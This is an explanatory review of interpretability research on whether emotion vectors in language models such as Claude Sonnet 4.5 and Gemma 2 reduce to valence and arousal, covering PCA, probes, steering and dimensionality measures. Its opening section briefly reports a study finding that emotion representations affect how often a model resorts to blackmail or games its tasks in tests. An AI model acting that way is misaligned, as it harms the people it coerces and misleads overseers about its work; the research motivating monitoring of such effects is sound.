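# Whether Language-Model Emotion Geometry Reduces to Valence and Arousal

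## What would it mean for emotion directions to reduce to valence and arousal?

Emotion vectors are directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to emotion concepts such as fear, pride or grief. To find the vector for fear, for example, researchers run texts about various emotions through the model and measure how its activity on the fearful texts differs from its activity on the rest. Psychologists have long described human feeling with two dimensions, valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is) and arousal (how activated or calm it is). The main axes along which emotion vectors differ resemble these two dimensions. If the vectors contain nothing else, "angry" inside a language model amounts to "unpleasant and worked up".

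Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* that emotion representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 influence how often the model resorts to blackmail or games its tasks in tests. They don't claim that the model feels anything. If valence and arousal account for such effects, anyone monitoring a model needs to track only those two quantities. Monitoring would require more if, for example, fear and anger had different effects despite their similar valence and arousal.

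### From text to an emotion vector

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from that vector and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds the update to the vector. This running vector is called the residual stream. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeats the Claude work on Google's open Gemma 2 family, whose smallest model has vectors of 2,304 numbers and 26 layers, and whose largest has vectors of 4,608 numbers and 46 layers. Each vector is a point in a space with that many dimensions, and a property of the text, such as being about fear, can correspond to a direction in that space.

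Sofroniew and colleagues started with a list of 171 emotion words. They had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character experiences a given emotion, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics, or 1,200 stories per emotion. Hollowell's version of the method uses the same 100 topics for every emotion, so a difference between the "proud" and "ashamed" stories should not come from one set being about weddings and the other about exams.

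Next the team ran the stories through the model and recorded the residual stream. They averaged it over each story's tokens from the 50th onward, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then averaged over all the stories for each emotion to get its mean vector.

They then subtracted the average of all 171 emotion means, M, from each emotion's mean. If m(fear) is the mean for fear, the fear vector is m(fear) − M. This removes what the stories have in common, such as being short, being in English, and having a character who feels something. It also makes every emotion vector relative to the list. The fear vector represents how fear differs from the average of these 171 emotions, and a list with a larger share of unhappy words would have a different zero point.

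In the last step, Sofroniew and colleagues ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions along which its activity varied most, taking enough of them to cover half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those directions. Hollowell, who used 500 neutral dialogues for the same purpose, suspects that such directions encode word frequency, length and formatting, but did not measure what they contain. The step seems to matter little in Claude's case, since Sofroniew and colleagues report that their qualitative findings also hold for the raw vectors. Most of their results come from one layer about two-thirds of the way up the model.

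### Components, probes and steering

The 171 vectors are points in a space with thousands of dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the direction along which the points vary most (the first principal component, or PC1), then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary most (PC2), and so on. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, PC1 accounts for 26% of the total variance, which is the points' average squared distance from their mean, and PC2 accounts for 15%. The calculation doesn't use human ratings, so researchers have to interpret and name the components themselves. They call PC1 "valence" after looking at which emotions are at its two ends, or after finding that positions along it correlate with people's ratings of pleasantness, as they do in Claude and Gemma.

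A probe is a simple formula for reading a property off the activations. An emotion vector can serve as its own probe. A researcher multiplies the "fear" vector, number by number, with the residual stream at some token and adds up the products. A large total means that the activity there points in the "fear" direction. In one test, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who felt great after taking Tylenol, and varied only the dose. The "terrified" probe's reading in the later layers was higher for 8,000 mg than for 1,000 mg, although the user's words were cheerful in both versions. Other probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) trained theirs on human-written emotion datasets in *Emotions Where Art Thou*. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model's output depends on it.

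Steering tests whether an emotion vector affects a model's output by adding the vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude choose between pairs of activities and scored each activity on the Elo scale used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector at the tokens naming an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. This is causal evidence that the vectors influence Claude's choices, but it doesn't show whether they reduce to valence and arousal. Steering adds every component of a vector, including any valence component, so "hostile" might lower the score merely because hostility is unpleasant.

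### The circle of affect and its disputed third axis

The two-dimensional picture comes from psychology, and its best-known statement is Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980). Russell proposed that emotions lie around a circle in a plane, with pleasure on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical. Most psychologists at the time instead treated emotions such as sadness, anxiety and anger as six to twelve separate factors. In Russell's study, 36 students sorted 28 emotion words into eight categories and arranged the categories in a ring. This placed the words around the circle in a sensible order: happy at about 8 degrees, astonished at 70, tense at 93, miserable at 189, sleepy at 272 and calm at 316.

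Another 34 students grouped the same words by similarity, and Russell looked for the map that best reproduced their groupings. The misfit was .288 with one dimension, .073 with two and .053 with three, so a third dimension improved the fit very little. The words again formed a circle, and "afraid" and "angry" are neighbours on both maps.

Russell also pointed out that the axes could be placed differently. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives excitement–depression and distress–contentment, which describe the same circle equally well. For language models, the plane therefore matters more than the choice of axes within it. If PC1 mixes valence and arousal, that alone is not evidence against the reduction.

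In the same paper, 343 students rated how they felt that day, and two components explained less than half of the variance (45.8%) in the 28 words. Russell attributed much of the unexplained variance to the unreliability of one-word ratings, and the next three components together added only 13.1%. But when he rotated a five-component solution, "angry" and "annoyed" formed a component of their own, and "alarmed", "astonished" and "afraid" formed another, even though the two groups are next to each other on the circle.

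In 1977, three years before the circumplex, Russell argued for a third dimension. He and Albert Mehrabian had people rate emotion words on pleasure, arousal and dominance. Dominance runs from feeling without control or influence to feeling influential and in control. According to the summary by Warren, Mulholland and Barker (2025) in *Music and art*, Russell and Mehrabian held that the three dimensions were necessary and sufficient for a wide range of emotion terms, and noted that without dominance one cannot separate angry from anxious, or alert from surprised. Pleasure and arousal were almost uncorrelated (.03), while pleasure and dominance correlated at .40.

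By 1980, Russell had come to regard dominance as a belief about an emotion's causes or consequences, and therefore not part of the feeling. Mehrabian kept dominance, and in *Pleasure-Arousal-Dominance* (1996) he argued that fear, sadness and anger require three dimensions. He cited a study of 135 emotion terms by Shaver and colleagues, in which the three-dimensional map helped separate basic emotion categories. *The World of Emotions is not Two-Dimensional* found four dimensions, with a sense of power or control ranking second, ahead of arousal. It covered three languages and used 144 features of emotions, including appraisals of events, bodily changes and tendencies to act.

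The number of emotion dimensions seems to depend a good deal on what people are asked. Russell found two dimensions in similarity judgements, while a long questionnaire about events, bodily reactions and actions produced four. Emotion vectors come from stories, which are full of such details, so it would be a little surprising if two dimensions described them exactly.

Theories of discrete emotions deny that a position in a valence-arousal space defines an emotion. On the account associated with Paul Ekman, anger, surprise, disgust, enjoyment, fear and sadness are distinct kinds. The dimensional view partly agrees. *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion* (Russell, 2003) combines valence and arousal into "core affect", a simple feeling that need not be about anything. On this account, an episode of fear or anger is core affect that a person attributes to some object, together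 with other processes that are not themselves emotional. Pride, for instance, is feeling good plus the thought that the good feeling is about oneself. So even Russell, who proposed the circumplex, does not hold that valence and arousal fully account for whole episodes of fear or anger, which are what text describes.

The 1977 ratings have since become the usual benchmark for language models. *Fine-grained Affective Processing Capabilities Emerging from Large Language Models* (2023) used 151 emotion terms from that source. Sofroniew's list of 171 emotions includes 45 of the rated ones, and those 45 are the benchmark for the two axes in both Claude and Gemma. The ratings are serviceable, but some are odd. *Enhancing Cognitive Models of Emotions with Representation Learning* (Guo and Choi, 2021) reprints 22 of them, in which "anxious" has a pleasure value of .01, almost exactly neutral, and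 "devastated" has a mildly pleasant value of .14. With only 45 words, a few such values can shift a correlation. Hollowell found that the small number of rated emotions, rather than the sample of stories, limited every test against the ratings.

### Three claims in one phrase

Any emotion vector v can be written as a sum of three parts:

v = a·V + b·A + r

Here V and A are the model's valence and arousal directions, a and b are the emotion's positions along them, and r is the remainder, the part of the vector outside the plane spanned by V and A (the valence–arousal subspace). The claim that emotion vectors reduce to valence and arousal means that r does not matter, which could be true in different ways.

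The claim that emotion directions reduce to valence and arousal could be a modest one, that two axes carry nearly all the variance between emotion vectors. Principal component analysis gives direct evidence about this variance claim.

Reduction could also mean that valence and arousal are enough to identify an emotion, so the remainder r doesn't help tell emotions apart. This identity claim needs a tolerance, because almost any two emotions have different coordinates when measured to enough decimal places. The fair tolerance is how much individual texts expressing the same emotion vary. If fearful and angry passages overlap almost completely in the valence-arousal plane, then valence and arousal do not identify fear.

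Alternatively, r could have no effect on what the model does. The behaviour claim is that a vector's valence and arousal alone determine its effects on behaviour, so steering with any two vectors that have the same a and b produces the same effects.

An example with invented numbers shows how the variance claim can hold while the behaviour claim fails. Suppose eight emotions occupy all the combinations of ±4 on valence, ±3 on arousal and ±1 on a third axis. The variances along the axes are 16, 9 and 1, so valence and arousal together account for about 96% of the total. By most standards, the variance claim holds. But each emotion has the same valence and arousal as one other emotion, and differs from it only on the third axis. If that axis determines whether the model writes a threat or an apology when provoked, the behaviour claim is false in an important case, even though the axis accounts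 for only about 4% of the variance.

If the third axis is stretched to ±10, its variance becomes 100, the plane's share falls to 20%, and the variance claim fails. The behaviour claim may still hold. For example, the third axis might record only whether the stories behind an emotion tend to take place indoors or outdoors, while the behaviour under study is which activities the model prefers. If the setting has no bearing on those preferences, they may still follow valence and arousal perfectly. The behaviour claim would fail for another behaviour, such as how often the model mentions the weather, so reports of steering results need to specify the behaviour tested.

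The identity claim can also hold when the variance claim fails. Emotion vectors could lie on a curved sheet, where valence and arousal determine each emotion's position. Principal component analysis would still need more than two axes to describe the sheet, because its axes are straight. Similarly, two coordinates locate every town on a paper map even after the map is rolled into a tube, which takes up three dimensions.

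### Anger and fear as a test case

Most pairs of emotions are poor tests of whether emotion directions reduce to valence and arousal. Joy and sadness, for example, differ in valence, arousal and dominance, so a probe that separates them, or a steering experiment in which they have opposite effects, fits every theory equally well. A good test needs two emotions that have similar valence and arousal but that people regard as different. Anger and fear are the standard choice. The table gives the Russell–Mehrabian ratings for anger and five other emotions, as Guo and Choi reprint them. It also gives each word's straight-line distance from "angry", first using only valence and arousal and then including dominance.

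| Word | Valence | Arousal | Dominance | Distance from "angry" in the plane | Distance with dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| angry | −.51 | .59 | .25 | – | – |
| embarrassed | −.46 | .54 | −.24 | .07 | .50 |
| afraid | −.64 | .60 | −.43 | .13 | .69 |
| furious | −.44 | .72 | .32 | .15 | .16 |
| terrified | −.62 | .82 | −.43 | .25 | .73 |
| disgusted | −.60 | .35 | .11 | .26 | .29 |

Afraid and angry differ by .13 in valence and .01 in arousal, but by .68 in dominance. In the valence-arousal plane, the nearest word to "angry" is "embarrassed", followed by "afraid" and then "furious". "Afraid" is also closer to "angry" (.13) than to "terrified" (.22). Adding dominance gives the order English speakers would expect, with "furious" nearest to "angry". Terrified and furious, the stronger versions of the two emotions, are likewise only .21 apart in the plane but .75 apart in dominance.

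If emotion directions reduce to valence and arousal, the anger and fear vectors should nearly coincide, probes should often confuse the two emotions, and steering with either vector should have much the same effect. If a model instead became confrontational under one vector and timid under the other, the difference would be hard to explain by a valence gap of .13, unless gaps of that size also produce large changes elsewhere.

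Dominance is not always so separate from valence. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) places the 27 categories of GoEmotions, a collection of labelled Reddit comments, on the valence, arousal and dominance scales, where dominance correlates with valence at .96. When valence is regressed out, anger has a remaining dominance of +.06 and fear −.04. Annoyance and disgust are also positive and nervousness is negative, so the direction of the difference agrees with the 1977 ratings, but the gap between anger and fear is smaller, at .10. The room for a third axis depends on whose measurements one uses and how one removes valence.

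Emotions that match on human ratings of valence and arousal also may not match inside the model. Sofroniew and colleagues describe PC1 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as running from fear and panic to joy and optimism, and PC2 as separating serene, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Fear is thus at an extreme of one component and anger at an extreme of the other, so the two may already differ along PC1 and PC2. An experimenter who finds that the fear and anger vectors differ has to check how much of the difference lies within the model's valence–arousal plane before attributing it to anything else.

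Dominance might explain a clear separation between anger and fear, in which case the right summary would have three numbers rather than the circumplex's two. Pairs of emotions that match closely on valence, arousal and dominance can test whether three numbers are enough. For example, "lonely" and "sad" differ by .02 in valence, .16 in arousal and .01 in dominance in the reprinted ratings, but loneliness is about the absence of other people and sadness need not be.

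## Do the main axes of emotion vectors match human ratings of valence and arousal?

Sofroniew and colleagues tested the hypothesis that PC1 represents valence using the 1977 Russell–Mehrabian human ratings. They computed the principal components of all 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, then correlated the positions of the 45 rated emotions along each component with their ratings. PC1 (26% of the variance) correlated with pleasantness at .81, and PC2 (15%) with arousal at .66.

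The team calls this result a "sanity check" that the vectors encode meaningful emotional structure. They expect that a simple embedding model run on the same stories, or even on the emotion words alone, might show something similar. They add that arousal is spread across PC2 and PC3 in a mix that depends on the layer, so the .66 figure applies only to PC2 at one layer.

### What a correlation of .81 means

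PC1 and the pleasantness ratings have a correlation of .81, so they share about two thirds of their variance (.81² = .66). Predicting each emotion's pleasantness from its position on PC1 would still produce errors 59% as large as those from giving every emotion the average rating. For PC2 and arousal, the shared variance is 44% and the errors are 75% as large.

So PC1 is closely related to valence but not identical to it. Some of the third of the variance that PC1 and the ratings don't share may come from errors in the ratings, such as the mildly pleasant score for "devastated", which lower the correlation even if PC1 tracks valence perfectly. But PC1 also seems to contain something besides pleasantness, since its negative end in Claude is fear and panic. If it measured only pleasantness, there would be no obvious reason for fear to rank below grief or misery.

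Valence explains much less of the variance between emotion vectors than the .66 it shares with PC1. PC1 accounts for 26% of the variance between vectors, and the ratings account for two thirds of PC1, so valence accounts for roughly 17% by this route. The same calculation for arousal and PC2 gives about 7%. These figures are rough because they use 45 emotions to represent all 171, and because the ratings may also correlate with later components. Still, even with a correlation of .81, most of the differences between emotion vectors could be unrelated to rated valence.

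The correlations are also imprecise because they are based on only 45 emotions. By the standard formula, the 95% interval is .68 to .89 for the valence correlation and .45 to .80 for arousal. A model with a valence correlation of .72 would not differ detectably from Claude.

### Replications in open models

Before the six-model study of Gemma 2, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the Claude analysis on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant. Anthropic had not released its stories, so Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new ones to the same design. PC1 correlated with pleasantness at .72 and PC2 with arousal at .67, and none of 5,000 random reshufflings of the ratings produced a correlation as high for either pair. The cross-correlations were low (−.13 between PC1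 and arousal, −.02 between PC2 and pleasantness), so the two components are not simply a rotated blend of the two ratings.

Part of the valence gap between Claude and Gemma may come from how the emotions are distributed. In Anthropic's published plot, the most pleasant emotions form a separate group at one end of PC1, which raises the linear correlation. In Gemma, the pleasant emotions are spread more evenly. Hollowell read this off the figure and could not measure it.

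The words at the ends of Gemma's PC2 give some reason to doubt that it is arousal. The top three are "playful", "outraged" and "indignant", and the bottom three are "nostalgic", "serene" and "depressed". None of the top three is a fear word, although people rate "terrified" as more aroused than "furious". PC2 may include some dominance, which is high for "furious" and low for "terrified". Hollowell notes that Reichman and colleagues described the leading components of their emotion space as resembling valence and dominance.

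In the six-model study, Hollowell ran the same stories through base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. The valence correlations all fell between .71 and .78, while the arousal correlations ranged from .36 to .67. Instruction tuning raised the valence correlation and lowered the arousal correlation at all three sizes. The average changes, +.06 for valence and −.08 for arousal, were smaller than .15, which Hollowell had set in advance as the smallest change worth counting.

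A separate team's paper, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), used different stories and ratings to study Apertus-8B, a fully open model, and Gemma-4-E4B, a small 2026 model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model wrote nine stories per emotion, far fewer than Claude's 1,200, and the team ran both sets through both models. The ratings came from the NRC lexicon, a large crowdsourced list of English words rated for valence, arousal and dominance. The table compares their results with the others.

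| Source | Model and stories | Layer | PC1 with valence | PC2 with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about two-thirds depth | .81 | .66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 2B, base | two-thirds depth | .71 | .50 |
| | Gemma 2 2B, tuned | two-thirds depth | .76 | .36 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, base | two-thirds depth | .72 | .58 |
| | Gemma 2 9B, tuned | two-thirds depth | .78 | .55 |
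| | Gemma 2 27B, base | two-thirds depth | .72 | .67 |
| | Gemma 2 27B, tuned | two-thirds depth | .77 | .58 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B, Apertus stories | best for each axis | .72 | .17 |
| | Apertus-8B, Gemma stories | best for each axis | .76 | .45 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B, Apertus stories | best for each axis | .79 | .21 |
| | Gemma-4-E4B, Gemma stories | best for each axis | .83 | .41 |

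The last four rows somewhat overstate the match with human ratings, because each figure is the highest among 31 or 40 layers. In Apertus-8B, the valence correlation is near zero for the first half of the network and then rises above .60. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks before the halfway point, and with the Apertus stories it falls to near zero by layer 18 and recovers only to about .2 in the final layers. If the team had fixed the layer at two-thirds depth, as the Claude and Gemma 2 studies did, they would probably have reported a failed replication for Gemma-4-E4B with the Apertus stories.

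The fall probably happens because some other difference between the stories overtakes valence as the largest source of variance, and valence moves to a lower component. It does not mean that Gemma-4-E4B stops representing valence, since van der Ben and colleagues found that the overall arrangement of emotions stayed similar across layers.

*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) gives less direct evidence. Jeong extracted vectors for 21 emotions from twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models in five of the six families had largely the same pattern of similarities between emotions, with rank correlations of .74 to .92. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to one developer, but models can share a pattern without having valence and arousal as their main axes. Jeong also found that the agreement depends heavily on method. When the vectors came from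 text that the models generated, changing settings such as the number of prompts and the token position cut the correlation between two versions of the same analysis to .02–.03.

*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (Choi and Weber, 2026) also reports that emotion representations in open models have a geometry resembling the valence–arousal model, with some curvature. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) extends the test to models that process both images and text. Across 21 sets of vectors, PC1 had a median correlation of .90 with human valence, ranging from .47 to .98. Fourteen sets had a correlation above .8 for valence with at least one list of ratings, but only four did for arousal. Each set contained only six emotions, and with six points, unrelated variables correlate beyond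 ±.81 about one time in twenty.

### Why the arousal axis is unstable

Hollowell does not count arousal as replicated in Gemma 2 27B, even though its correlation of .67 is almost identical to Claude's. Hollowell required each axis to remain consistent across depths and across emotion lists of different sizes, and arousal failed both requirements.

The correlation between PC2 and arousal changes sign repeatedly in the lower layers, from −.28 at layer 10 to +.47 at layer 17 and −.41 at layer 26. It is consistently positive only from layer 27 onward, reaching .67 at layer 31, where Hollowell did the main analysis, and .74 at layer 38. The correlation for valence is much more stable, starting at about .5 and averaging .74 over layers 27 to 34.

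The instability arises because PC2 explains only slightly more variance than PC3 (13.4% versus 11.6% in Gemma 2 27B). When two components are that close, the data hardly determine which direction is second, much as an almost round ellipse has no clear long axis. A small change in the stories, the emotions or the layer can rotate both components within the plane they span, so PC2 can become less aligned with arousal even if the arousal direction stays the same.

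The correlations fit this explanation. At layer 26, PC2 alone has an absolute correlation of .41 with arousal, while the best combination of PC2 and PC3 reaches .71. At layer 31, the figures are .67 and .75. Adding a second predictor can never worsen the fit, but with 45 emotions this effect is too small to explain the increase at layer 26.

Small models can be just as sensitive to the choice of layer. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so two-thirds of the way through is layer 17.33, which Hollowell rounded to 17. The base model's arousal correlation is .50 at layer 17 and .66, the same as Claude's, at layer 18. The apparent improvement in arousal correlation from the 2B base model to the 27B base model depends almost entirely on that rounding.

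The choice of emotions also matters. When Hollowell computed the components from the 45 rated emotions instead of all 171, arousal moved to PC3 in all six models, correlating with it at .67 to .77. When the 45 emotions were resampled, arousal returned to PC2 in only 25% to 36% of draws. With random sets of 27 emotions, arousal left PC2 in about two-thirds of draws in Gemma 2 27B, and the median correlation fell to .43.

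Changing the ratings has a smaller effect. The arousal correlation for Gemma 2 27B drops from .67 to .64 with the NRC lexicon, which covers 161 of the 171 emotions, and to .50 with a third set of ratings, by Warriner and colleagues.

The arousal correlation depended more on the stories than on the model. Both models that van der Ben and colleagues studied had arousal correlations above .40 with the Gemma stories and no higher than .21 with the Apertus stories. Because both models showed this pattern, it cannot be explained by each model representing only its own writing well. The team suspects that the Gemma stories vary more in intensity and in bodily signs of excitement, but they did not analyse the texts.

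This is evidence against treating PC2 as the arousal axis, but much weaker evidence against the idea that models represent arousal. It also affects any test of whether emotion vectors reduce to valence and arousal, because a researcher who removes PC1 and PC2 may leave a good deal of arousal information on PC3 and could mistake it for evidence of something beyond those two dimensions.

### Fitting the axes to ratings

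One way around the problem is to look for the directions that best predict valence and arousal, whichever components they involve. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this for Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They built 27 emotion vectors from GoEmotions, the collection of labelled Reddit comments, by averaging the last-token activations for each emotion and subtracting the average for neutral comments. They also asked the model to rate each of the 27 emotion words for valence and arousal from −1 to +1, and averaged its ratings over three wordings of the question.

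They then centred the 27 vectors and computed each emotion's scores on the first k principal components. Call this table of scores Z, and the centred valence ratings y. Ridge regression finds the weights β that make the following quantity as small as possible:

‖Zβ − y‖² + λ‖β‖²

The first term is the squared error in predicting the ratings. The second penalises large weights, which makes the regression less likely to fit noise in the data. Summing the components, each multiplied by its weight, gives a single direction in activation space, the valence axis. The same procedure with the arousal ratings gives the arousal axis, and a final step makes the two axes perpendicular.

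In Llama, positions on the fitted axes correlated with the ratings at .97 for valence and .87 for arousal. In the Qwen3 models, the correlations were .96 and .97 for valence, and .79 and .81 for arousal.

These results measure how well the axes reproduce the same 27 ratings that the regression used to find them. Sun and colleagues report no fit for emotions left out of the regression. With so few emotions, a regression can fit well by chance. Once centred, 27 vectors span at most 26 dimensions, so a regression on 26 components with no penalty could match any 27 ratings perfectly. Even with ten components, such a regression would explain 10/26 of the variance in random ratings on average, which corresponds to a correlation of about .62. The penalty reduces these chance fits but doesn't eliminate them.

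The valence result hardly depends on the regression. Without any fitting, PC1 alone reaches .89 in Llama's best layer and exceeds .80 in most of the middle layers. For arousal, the best single component reaches only .54, and any higher figure comes from the regression. Hollowell got a similar .89 for arousal in Gemma 2 27B by fitting several components, and the random sets of 27 emotions reproduced the weak single-component result. The two teams' findings therefore agree better than they first appear to. The GoEmotions list may also make arousal harder to recover, because it has few calm emotions. Llama gave negative arousal ratings to only two of the 27, disappointment and sadness.

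Sun and colleagues also repeated the regression with human ratings from the NRC lexicon in place of the model's own. The arousal fit in Llama rose from .87 to .95. The valence axes from the two sets of ratings were nearly parallel, with a cosine above .90 at every layer of all three models. For the arousal axes, the lower bound on the cosine was only .65, which allows an angle of up to 49 degrees. A cosine of .65 is far above chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but two reasonable sets of ratings can still produce noticeably different arousal axes.

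A better test of the axes uses words that played no part in fitting them. The team ran 44,728 words from the NRC lexicon through Llama and compared each word's position on the axes with its human ratings. The correlation was .71 for valence and .23 for arousal, each at its best layer. The valence axis thus generalizes to ordinary vocabulary, sharing half its variance with the human ratings, while the arousal axis shares about 5%.

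Sun and colleagues attribute the weak arousal result to missing context, since how arousing something is depends on the situation and a single word doesn't supply one. This is probably part of the explanation, but the human raters also saw single words and agreed well enough to produce usable norms. The axis may also measure arousal in general poorly because it was fitted to 27 emotion words, most of which name fairly aroused states.

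Their best-known result is a plot in which the 27 emotion vectors form a rough circle on the fitted axes, like Russell's circumplex. This is weaker evidence than it looks. If the regression fitted the ratings perfectly, each vector's position would just be the model's rating of that word, up to a shift and a rescaling. The plot would then show that the model's ratings form a circle, perhaps only because Llama has learned how people rate emotion words. The actual fits, .97 and .87, are nearly that good.

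Sun and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the method does not strictly guarantee a circle because the ratings are of words whereas the vectors come from Reddit comments. Even so, a flexible regression on 27 points can produce much of the agreement by itself. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled ratings would show how much.

Plots on unsupervised axes don't have this weakness, because the axes are computed without the ratings and the emotions could have landed anywhere. In Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found "outraged" and "nervous" in the unpleasant, aroused quadrant of the PC1–PC2 plane, "excited" and "cheerful" in the pleasant, aroused quadrant, "loving" and "hopeful" in the pleasant, calm quadrant, and "depressed" and "sullen" in the unpleasant, calm quadrant. This supports the view that the plane captures valence and arousal, though emotions can fall in the expected quadrants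 without forming a circle.

In *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compressed features from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B for thousands of emotion-related English and Chinese words into three dimensions, using a method that used the emotion labels. All three dimensions correlated with both valence and arousal. Information about both ratings is clearly present in both languages, but a similar caution applies because the labels helped shape the space and no dimension was specific to either rating.

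### How much is already in the words?

Sofroniew and colleagues guessed that a simple embedding model would show the same axes, and they were about half right. An embedding assigns each word or token a fixed vector, whatever the context. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* fitted axes to human ratings of 13,915 words in GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates transformers, and reports correlations of .73 for valence and .58 for arousal. Valence needed 18 principal components and arousal 80, so arousal is again spread across more components. With this many words, a fit using 80 components is unlikely to be accidental.

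GloVe's .58 suggests that missing context is not the main reason Sun and colleagues' arousal axis reaches only .23 on isolated words. GloVe vectors have no access to the surrounding sentence either, yet they contain a fair amount of information about arousal. The comparison isn't quite even, because the GloVe axis was fitted directly to word ratings, while the Llama axis had to transfer from 27 emotions to the whole vocabulary.

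Hollowell built a different baseline from the embedding tables of the six Gemma 2 models, which assign each token a fixed vector before the first layer runs. Hollowell averaged these vectors over each story and computed emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way, so neither word order nor any computation by the network could contribute. PC1 correlated with valence at .48 to .51. PC2's correlation with arousal was only .13 to .18 and was not significant in any model.

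By two-thirds depth, the valence correlations were .21 to .29 higher and the arousal correlations .24 to .49 higher. A good part of the valence axis therefore reflects which words the stories contain. The cleaning step mattered more here than it did for Claude. Without it, the valence correlation at the embedding table was between .03 and .07 in the four smaller models and .38 in the two largest.

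Given the GloVe result, the network may not have to build arousal for itself, to use Hollowell's phrase. Arousal may already be in Gemma's embedding table, spread over many small components that the layers above combine into a larger one. The Gemma baseline would have missed this because it checked only whether arousal is the second-largest axis of the embedding-based vectors, whereas the GloVe regression could draw on 80 components. Hollowell raises the possibility that valence depends on vocabulary and arousal on situation, but says that these tests can't settle it.

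## How many dimensions do the emotion vectors use?

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first two principal components explain 41% of the variance between emotion vectors (26% and 15%), so 59% lies in other directions. No other plane can explain more, including one fitted to human ratings of valence and arousal.

Gemma 2 gives similar results. In the six models Hollowell compared, PC1 and PC2 together explain between 40% and 45% of the variance. In the base 27B model, the first three components explain 51.7%, so even if valence, arousal and dominance matched them perfectly, nearly half of the variance would be unexplained.

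PC1's share of the variance depends on the layer. Hollowell recomputed the components at each of the 46 layers of the base 27B model. PC1's share peaks at 43% at layer 10, averages about 27% over layers 27 to 34, and rises to about 42% at the last layer. It is therefore near its lowest at the usual layer, two-thirds of the way up. The higher share at layer 10 adds little support for the two-dimensional view, because PC1 correlates less with valence there. PC2's share hardly changes with depth, so even at layer 10 the two components would leave more than 40% of the variance unexplained.

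These figures contradict the claim that two axes carry nearly all the variance between emotion vectors. The shortfall would matter little if the remaining variance were noise.

### Structure or noise?

A different set of stories would give slightly different emotion vectors. This sampling noise can point in almost any direction, so it could produce many small components that have nothing to do with emotion.

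To put an upper limit on the noise, Hollowell built two sets of vectors for each model, one from each half of the stories. The median cosine between matching vectors was .944 to .956. Even if noise explains the whole shortfall from 1, it makes up only about 5% of the squared length of a vector built from half of the stories. Averaging over twice as many stories halves that share, to about 2.5% for the full vectors. The variance outside the first two components is more than twenty times as large.

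The half-and-half comparison can't detect consistent quirks of the stories. If Claude's stories about nostalgia nearly always feature an attic and a box of photographs, both halves will contain attics, and the attic will look like part of "nostalgic".

### Two ways to count dimensions

The share of the first two components says how much is left over, but not whether the remainder fills one more dimension or a hundred. A common summary is the participation ratio. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the principal components, then

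participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If k components have equal variance and the others have none, the participation ratio is k. The eight invented emotions from the first section have variances of 16 for valence, 9 for arousal and 1 for a third axis, so their ratio is 26² / (256 + 81 + 1) = 676 / 338 = 2. The emotions occupy three dimensions, but the third axis adds little to the ratio because its variance is small. If that variance rises to 100, the ratio falls to about 1.5, because that axis then holds most of the variance. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, not how much each dimension matters for behaviour.

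Hollowell computed it for all six Gemma 2 models:

| Gemma 2 model | PC1 + PC2 share | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, base | 44% | 6.90 |
| 2B, tuned | 45% | 6.88 |
| 9B, base | 44% | 7.34 |
| 9B, tuned | 43% | 7.61 |
| 27B, base | 40% | 8.39 |
| 27B, tuned | 40% | 8.27 |

Claude's ratio must be in the same region, because the variance shares of its first two components limit it to between 5.6 and 10.8. No later component can exceed PC2's 15%, so the ratio is lowest when the other 59% is split into three components at 15% and one at 14%. It is highest when the 59% is spread evenly over all the remaining components.

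The Gemma figure mostly reflects the three largest components and obscures a long tail of smaller ones. In the base 27B model, the 48% of variance beyond PC3 has its own participation ratio of about 14, so no single additional axis would account for the rest.

The other measure, TwoNN (short for "two nearest neighbours"), published by Elena Facco and colleagues in 2017, estimates how many dimensions the points fill locally. For each point, it divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. With more dimensions, there is much more room just beyond the nearest neighbour, so the second-nearest tends to be only slightly farther away. If the points are spread evenly in d dimensions, the chance that the ratio exceeds x is x⁻ᵈ, and its median is 2^(1/d), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 in a plane and 1.19 in four dimensions. TwoNN uses this relationship to estimate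 d from the observed ratios.

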